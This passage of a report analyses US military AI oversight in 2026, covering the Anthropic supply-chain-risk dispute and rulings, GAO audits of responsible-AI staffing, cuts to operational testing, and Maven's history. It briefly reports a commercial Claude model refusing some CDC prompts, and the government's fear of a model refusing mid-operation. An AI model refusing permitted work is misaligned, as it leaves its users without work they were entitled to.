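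The September memorandum on counter-drone systems has the most detailed rules for speeding up approval. Hegseth reissued it in a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the original, every approval step needs a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to settle disputes. One service must use another's earlier results where they fit the same threat, and cannot repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials can give temporary approval while the paperwork continues.

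Several of these ideas would suit decision-support tools, especially approvals that expire. The memorandum also tells commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, which is reasonable when a drone is approaching a base. But officials must sign an explanation when they reject a request, and must record unresolved delays and denials. The memorandum's summary mentions no equivalent duty for approvals. Vaughan found a similar imbalance at NASA before the *Challenger* launch. Requiring a short signed reason for approvals too would take little time and give investigators a record.

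The rules for classified networks may change next. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, ordered the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board to study how commercial AI and cloud services could run on those networks. MeriTalk reports that the study will examine whether several military services and intelligence organisations could accept a single security authorisation, or recognise each other's. It will also cover suppliers' access to networks and customer data, purchasing rules, the organisation of software work and the management of AI models.

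Hegseth had called for rapid mutual recognition of these approvals in January. Nine months later Michael was still asking whether a common system was feasible, which suggests that ordering mutual recognition does not settle how organisations with different secrets and networks will trust each other's work. The study must begin by 26 November 2026 and end within twelve months unless the board receives an extension. It could finish about five months after the deadline for the assessment framework Congress required.

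## Contract terms and the dispute over suppliers' limits

A company that supplies a model to an armed force can add its own check to the military's reviews through a usage policy, a list of uses that customers agree to avoid. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, uses its policy to exclude applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", according to company evidence quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order is the fullest public account of how the Pentagon bought and tested a language model.

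The policy depends mostly on the customer choosing to follow it. Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic also cannot see what the military types into Claude Gov or block a forbidden use, so it would learn of a breach only if someone reported it.

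A usage policy restricts what a model may be used for and does not measure how well it performs. In the invented case of the lorry beside the barn, a ban on fully autonomous attacks would still let a language model summarise the evidence, because the commander makes the decision. Using the model this way would comply with the policy even if half its summaries linked the radar trace to the wrong vehicle, while using it for a forbidden purpose would be a breach however accurate it was. Removing a usage policy leaves every military review formally unchanged, but it removes a limit that could matter where no review applies or where officials have waived one.

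### The "any lawful use" clause

In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

A usage policy requires both the supplier and the department to accept a purpose, whereas the clause lets the department decide alone, with its own lawyers the first to judge what is lawful. The department also becomes solely responsible for checking whether the model is good enough for the task. The law of war requires commanders to take precautions against harming civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate for software. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause would cover a model used in an autonomous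 weapon that had passed its legal review.

A contract clause cannot change how a model behaves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A buyer who wants fewer refusals needs a differently configured model as well as a different contract, and then has to test the new configuration for other faults.

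### How the dispute developed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the security reviewers approved the company with those limits in place.

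In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives department staff access to commercial models. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

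Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

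Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He said the department had declined an offer of joint research to improve reliability. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on the grounds that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with data the government can already buy. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

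The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore less about the military's plans than about whether a supplier could hold it to them by contract. Anthropic's limits did not restrict most decision support. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses and did not object to them.

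On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that Hegseth had no authority to extend the contractor ban beyond work on Pentagon contracts, and that the company's two limits had not affected any government mission it knew of.

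Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said that at a meeting in December, company leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

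Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took. CNBC later reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phase-out allowed this, and suddenly removing a tool in wartime is also risky. But continued use is hard to reconcile with a belief that the supplier was likely to sabotage the tool during an operation.

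### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
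| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She also found that the department had broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who also chairs the Barrier Removal Board, wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

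Anthropic's head of public sector work also declared in the case that cloud providers and the department evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government did not dispute this account and relied on it in its argument, so it is good evidence that the department kept some form of pre-deployment review for Claude, although tests with sample prompts are closer to developmental testing than to operational testing.

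The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The judges accepted the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

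By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still found enough risk because the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon.

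On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

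The court had not decided by 20 November, so going into December the most recent ruling still allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker reported that he also said Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans go well beyond the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations. Michael may have been describing a different version of the policy, or the two accounts may conflict.

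### The case for each side

The government's best argument concerns democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the military does, but neither can replace the head of a private company who chooses the wrong limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (reported by MeriTalk). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Countries can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so a supplier and a commander could easily disagree about whether a particular use was forbidden. A headquarters with several suppliers might also have to follow different policies for each.

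This argument is strong against a company that wants to approve each operation, as Michael alleged, but weaker against a fixed exclusion that both sides sign in advance. Commanders can plan around a fixed exclusion, and the department can buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows things about its model that the buyer does not. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer with too few testers might discover those failures only in use. The department's own lawyers strengthened this argument. They told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them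 as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The developer's knowledge has limits too. An error rate measured in Anthropic's offices may not hold for classified data, and Amodei's public statement contained no test results that outsiders could check. Technical expertise also supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. The company did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a concern about performance. But whether existing law gives citizens enough privacy is a political question, on which a developer has no special authority.

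In court, each side made an argument that weakened its own position in the contract dispute. Anthropic stressed that the Pentagon tests its models thoroughly, which makes a supplier's own limits look less necessary. The government argued that its tests could reveal little, which is a reason to listen to a developer's warnings. The two claims are partly compatible, because testers can measure how often a model answers ordinary questions correctly and still miss a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. But a department that cannot rule out hidden flaws should be equally cautious about other suppliers' models, since the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

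The designation may also affect what other companies say. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no developer could keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This prediction would be hard to test, since a company that keeps quiet about a weakness leaves little evidence of its silence.

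### Eight suppliers on classified networks

In early March, Claude was the only AI system operating in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic.

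Having more suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one. If a model performs badly or its maker withdraws it, a headquarters can switch to another. But each model makes different mistakes, so after a switch, operators can no longer rely on what they learned about the old model's weaknesses. Testers also have more models to examine. If six companies each released a new model every two months, testers would have three to examine each month, each subject to Hegseth's 30-day target.

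The "any lawful use" order covers every contract for AI services, and its deadline fell about ten weeks after 1 May, so the new agreements probably contain the clause or were due to gain it. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but at least one may have negotiated some protection of its own. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, then apologised for its tone. His remark is poor evidence of how the layer works, because he was an angry competitor.

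An agreement of this kind shows that officials have accepted a supplier, but not which version of a model passed which test, or for what task. The testing described in Lin's order was for Claude, and a good result for Claude does not show how often another company's model misreads a report.

A contract can show which purposes the parties allow, how quickly updates must arrive, and whether the supplier has to report faults or give testers access. Finding out whether a unit kept to the permitted purposes, or how often the tool misled its users, takes test results and records of actual use, which a contract can require people to produce. The Pentagon could, for example, require each supplier to hand over its test results and a list of known failures with every new model. It would then benefit from the developer's knowledge without giving the company a say in operations, provided it had enough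 testers to check what the suppliers sent.

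## Audits and staffing records of the review bodies

When a supplier sends the Pentagon a list of its model's known failures, the department still needs staff to read the list and try out the model. The best public evidence on how many people can do this work comes from Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2026 the GAO examined the small Pentagon team that promotes responsible AI and the office that oversees operational tests. Both had far fewer staff than the department had once authorised.

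### The GAO audit of October 2026

In a report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025, senators asked for a review of how the Pentagon carried out and oversaw its guidance on responsible AI. GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), on 14 October 2026. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, each a specific situation in which staff use AI. Officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

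GAO surveyed ten components (services and agencies within the department) about one selected use case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, also mentions tools that process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The survey totals therefore mix decision support with other uses.

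The answers about organisation were mostly reassuring. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. The answers about particular tools were less reassuring. Four respondents said none of their tool's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor their tool's outputs after deployment, but the other three did not know whether anyone would.

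A requirement is a written statement of what a buyer wants from a product, and testers judge the product against it. For the vision model in the invented lorry case, a requirement might set a maximum rate of false alarms on wet farmland. If the requirements omit reliability and a way to switch the model off, the model can pass every test without anyone checking either.

Six respondents had identified risks of using their tool in operations, and four had not. The teams that identified risks must have looked for them and can plan for them. The other four may have had a harmless tool, been too early in their projects to identify risks, or not done a proper risk assessment.

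Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, confirmed to NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. She said the tenets were "a memo", not a department instruction. The department had signalled that its components should follow them but had not made them binding. A component that ignored the tenets therefore bypassed no required check, unless another rule imposed the same one. "Never applied" describes those four cases better than "bypassed". Such a gap is harder for auditors to find because nobody has to sign a waiver.

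The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before Hegseth signed his "AI-first" memorandum in January 2026. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers describe practice under the older policy. They cannot show how the memorandum affected the checks, although some press coverage discussed the two together.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. In a random sample, a finding of four in ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent, but the auditors did not choose the cases at random, so even that range does not apply. The survey does show that, four years after the deputy secretary issued the tenets, some Pentagon projects had started without requirements that reflected them.

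### Three people for responsible AI

GAO's findings about the CDAO are firmer and don't depend on the ten survey answers. In 2023 the office's Responsible AI Division received authority to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the division was restructuring. With three staff, the division had one person for every 126 reported use cases, although the components themselves are supposed to do most of the work of applying the tenets.

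Officials described the division's job as speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy barriers. This double purpose predates Hegseth, as the Biden administration's 2022 pathway presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument can win support for reviewers in a department that values speed, but it helps them less when their check would delay a tool that commanders already like.

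The division has also moved further from the top of the department. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has also chaired the Barrier Removal Board since January 2026. Division staff who objected to the board waiving a test would be objecting to a decision by their own superior.

The division convenes the Responsible AI Working Council, where components can compare problems and solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials at four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists inconsistent interpretations of the guidance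 among the problems the council should resolve. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that defines its duties or sets how often it must meet.

By April 2026, almost four years into the pathway, the department had finished 35 of its 64 planned efforts, or 55 per cent. One of the first was appointing a responsible AI lead in each component. That is easier than building a test method or monitoring a tool in use, so the percentage may overstate the progress.

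The council's lapse began before Hegseth took office in January 2025, under the administration that had written the pathway, so hostility to safeguards is a poor explanation for how it started. A staff shortage fits better, since the same few people had to write new guidance for chatbots and run the existing forum. Decisions from above played a larger part in the 2026 vacancies, which officials linked to the restructuring.

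GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

The Defense Department's response to older GAO audits is mixed. After one audit, the CDAO issued guidance in March 2024 that set up a yearly review of the AI strategy, and GAO agreed that this met the intent of its recommendation. Another audit asked the department to define and identify its AI workforce, and the department only partly agreed. It planned to assign job codes by September 2026 and said it needed more money, but GAO reported that it had sent no further information by September 2025. Until it identifies these workers, the department cannot tell whether it has enough specialists to test hundreds of tools, or where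 they work.

GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations. In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons also worried that agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

### The cut to operational testing

DOT&E is better protected than the Responsible AI Division because it exists by statute. Congress created it in 1983 out of concern that weak systems were entering service after inadequate tests, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, so the services do not choose the head of the office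 that judges their trials.

The statute left Hegseth free to reduce the staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an order dated 27 May, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. In his view, these functions did not support agility or efficient use of resources, and they affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. In both this order and the memorandum of January 2026, which let the Barrier Removal Board waive "non-statutory requirements", Hegseth treated what Congress had not expressly required as removable.

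Hegseth limited the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people had worked there before, 82 of them civilians. It lists a senior leader in addition to the new limit of 45, but Breaking Defense (2025) counts that person among the 30 civilians. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and appointed Carroll Quade, the navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties. Quade knew the subject well, but he came from one of the services that the office oversees.

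Reported sizes of the cut range from just over half to about three-quarters, mainly because some press accounts count people and others count authorised posts.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the office, civilian and military | 94 | 45 (the order's limit) | 52% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 | 35% |

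The order projected savings of $300 million a year, or about $6 million for each of the 49 people removed. Staff cuts alone could not save that much, so most of the savings must have been expected from elsewhere, presumably from the contractors. The headcount may therefore understate how much working capacity the office lost.

The reduction was also proportionally much larger than in the rest of the department, which lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025. MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Cut Civilian Workforce Without Consistent Impact Analysis* notes that federal law requires an analysis before the secretary reduces planned civilian staffing. GAO found that the department had not consistently analysed the effects of its reductions. Officials had received no guidance on how or when to do so.

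Hegseth gave a more general defence in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should accept more disappointing purchases if troops got useful equipment sooner. This is sensible when the old equipment is the greater danger, as it was for soldiers who faced roadside bombs in Iraq. But operational tests show whether equipment fails in the hands of its users, so cutting them can hide the operational risk Hegseth wanted to reduce. Senator Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging".

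Some of DOT&E's work probably did duplicate other testing. A programme whose own testers are competent and candid gains little from a second review by DOT&E. The second review matters most when a service badly wants the system, as the army did when it kept using Patriot after testers had reported that it mistook aircraft for missiles. A uniform staffing limit reduces both redundant and useful reviews unless the remaining officials can tell which programmes need a second one.

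### Tests dropped and tests kept

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the main evidence on what happened next. GAO did the work between January and June 2026 and sent it to Congress as a letter and briefing on 30 June. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the results. The oversight list names the programmes whose tests DOT&E supervises. It held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then lost 92 in one year.

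Some of those programmes did not lose a test they needed, because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled or merged them. DOT&E itself decided that others no longer needed oversight. That last reason is hard to interpret, because an office with half its former staff has a reason to find some oversight unnecessary. Responsible Statecraft's article reports that the list fell from 251 to 152, a slightly steeper drop, and Lebanon24 does not explain the difference.

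Although the list of programmes got shorter, the number per person rose from about 2.8 before the order to 3.8 afterwards, assuming the office had the 45 staff the order allowed. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often outside their own background. They pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deception. Decision-support tools depend on radio links and sensor data that an enemy will try to corrupt, so it would be hard to test one realistically without electronic warfare specialists.

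Coverage was especially thin for the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding new equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual purchasing steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes. The action officers warned that the services could use this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid tests that the law requires, but they did not report that any service had done so.

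GAO concluded that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not confirm any case in which the office missed a problem in a fielded system because of the cut. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, since a fault that no tester recorded may stay unknown until the equipment fails in use.

The record so far suggests that this review has been weakened. The office retains its statutory duties and supervises 173 programmes, but with fewer staff and a narrower scope. The published totals do not separate decision-support software from ships and missiles, so readers cannot tell from them how many such tools had independent operational oversight before the cut, or how many have it now.

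### Test reports behind an access card

By August 2026 DOT&E had also removed its annual reports from public view, including material that had been available for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

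Software can combine facts from thousands of pages faster than a human analyst can, but the argument applies better to future reports than to old ones, which foreign governments have had up to 25 years to copy. Some direct links to the reports still worked after the office removed the pages that led to them. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, has also archived the reports and oversight lists (POGO, 2026).

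Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained to Hegseth in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They accept that some findings must stay classified, but they point out that the law already requires the director to submit an unclassified version at the same time. Biden's Pentagon had earlier tried to put the reports into a restricted category, but gave up after public criticism.

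Legislators can still demand test results, and officers with an access card can read them. Outside researchers, most allied staffs and soldiers' relatives lose more access. Before the change, an analyst could compare several years of oversight lists and notice when a programme disappeared. The comparison might also have shown whether a decision-support tool had ever been listed.

### The offices for civilian harm

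Checks after a strike can reveal errors that every earlier review missed, such as the mislabelled lorry in the invented case. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to assign permanent staff to these checks at operational commands and at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close the centre and a policy office that worked to reduce civilian harm. The reports do not show how many investigations stopped. An order from the secretary cannot repeal the law that established the centre, but the centre could continue to exist in law with hardly any staff.

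Losing these specialists would mainly weaken monitoring after a tool is fielded. It would also affect later tests, because people who have studied past misidentifications know which situations to include in a trial. For example, a tester who has never heard of displaced families sheltering in a barn may not think to test for it.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and job titles, so the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The technology and the existing laws and regulations on AI did not change. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

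The office then redesigned its website and removed details of its structure and priorities. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the office's leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directed the Maven Smart System programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held that post and that several other senior roles were vacant.

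The programme director would normally arrange a tool's tests and decide what to do about reports of errors. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". A reorganisation can leave posts unsettled for a few weeks, and soldiers who use Maven may know from internal directories whom to call, but companies that supply algorithms and legislators who pay for them also need to know who is responsible for the results.

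The change also makes GAO's staffing figures harder to update. The old site's details would not have revealed every vacancy, but outsiders could use them to begin checking. Outsiders who want to know whether the Responsible AI Division has filled its seven empty posts must now wait for the department to tell GAO or Congress.

### Britain's account of itself

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a broader but less independent account. It describes the work of the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, a role the ministry created under *JSP 936*. Seventeen organisations, from the army to the hydrographic office, have nominated one. Each officer submits a yearly statement on whether the organisation has suitable procedures for AI, and supports it with evidence that an auditor could check. The officers do not develop, test or certify systems. Programme leaders manage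 most risks locally and refer the more serious ones upwards.

The ministry says its progress is "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. Specialists often supported the senior officers alongside their main jobs, and the ministry accepts that this will not be enough as AI spreads. It favours having responsible AI officers in individual units to report incidents and pass on guidance, and cites the Georgetown brief by Probasco and her colleagues in support.

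The ministry also concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". This is harder to accept because it relies on senior officers' assessments of their own organisations. The passage on support staff gives no number of posts or vacancies, so readers cannot work out a proportion similar to GAO's figure of three posts in ten. An ethics panel that includes outside critics has met ten times since 2021 and can challenge the ministry, but its role is advisory.

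In an independent audit, people outside the department choose the questions, ask for the records and decide what to publish. GAO's evidence still varies in strength. The ten survey answers are officials' descriptions of their own projects, much like the British statements, whereas the number of unfinished efforts comes from the CDAO's records.

When a ministry reports on itself, its officials can cover every organisation, including those that auditors would not have time to visit, and they know where the difficulties are. Their admissions usually deserve more trust than their praise of their own work, although reporting a shortage of skilled staff can also support a request for money. Britain's auditors could examine the evidence behind a sample of the 17 statements to find out how far to trust the rest.

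### Reviews inside faster procurement

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), includes cases from Ukraine, the United States and Britain. It draws on public documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with selected procurement officials and other specialists. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the project. SIPRI's researchers are independent of the three governments studied, but unlike government auditors, they have no right to demand internal records.

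They found that states are speeding up purchases by working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps and trying different ways to make sure that a product is lawful, safe and reliable. It "remains difficult to establish" how these states apply their responsible AI commitments under the faster procedures. This lack of evidence does not show that the states have abandoned their reviews, and some checks may take place without any public record.

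Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state can move quickly and still keep its legal and ethical commitments. Close contact with a supplier lets officials ask whether they need the tool at all. Buying in steps gives a named person several points at which to approve or stop the work. Both benefits take deliberate effort, because close contact can also bring officials closer to the supplier's view, and buying in steps can divide a decision into so many parts that nobody seems responsible for it.

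Goussac and Boulanin's main advice is that states turn the principles into testable requirements before inviting companies to bid. Four of GAO's ten respondents reported no match with the tenets at this stage. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. A company could then design for those limits instead of correcting a finished product. A written requirement would have obliged RCA to give the Aegis display the climb indicator that Matt Jaffe wanted.

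Publishing error limits would give an enemy useful information, such as that a vision model may miss one launcher in twenty. Also, no single error rate would suit both a maintenance program and a target list. Officials could publish the method and the required documents while keeping the most sensitive thresholds in the contract. They would still need their own specialists to test the supplier's claims, which Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge is difficult because of the technical knowledge required, commercial secrecy and constant updates.

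States are also working through these problems separately. The two researchers propose adding procurement to the agenda of international talks on military AI so that governments can learn from one another. The Pentagon has lacked a routine way to learn even from its own purchases. GAO reported before its October audit that department policy did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. For that earlier report, GAO reviewed 13 purchases at four federal agencies, and it says all four agreed to change their policies. Until the Pentagon's new policy takes effect, its officials are not required to record these lessons.

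## Maven in American and NATO operations

Department-wide totals show how much capacity the reviewers lost, but not what happened to the checks on any one tool. The Maven Smart System has an unusually long public history for a military decision-support tool, from an experiment with drone video in 2017 to the air campaign against Iran in 2026.

### A pilot project for drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created Project Maven in a memorandum of 26 April 2017 because China's military use of AI worried him. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps ran the project under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, with about $70 million to start. By December the team had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train its vision models, and the software had reached analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State. American special forces also used it that year against al-Shabaab in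 East Africa.

Shanahan and Cukor presented Maven as decision support with a human in charge, which kept it outside the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon usually bought software as it bought hardware, with research, development and tests before production, but Cukor's team bought Maven under a flexible contract that counted it as permanent research and development. This let developers keep updating the software, but it also removed the step into production, before which a buyer normally asks for final test results.

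Google was the first large technology partner, under a contract worth about $9 million. It withdrew in 2018 after employees protested the purpose of the work, not its accuracy, and the military kept using the software.

Palantir took over and built a platform for whole headquarters. The government owns the Maven-specific settings, but Palantir kept the rights to the core platform beneath them, so government testers probably need the company's cooperation to examine it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the platform draws on more than 150 data sources. Its display outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The platform also proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target. The blue outlines depend on the underlying lists, so a school that nobody has entered as a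 protected site will not be outlined.

### Exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps

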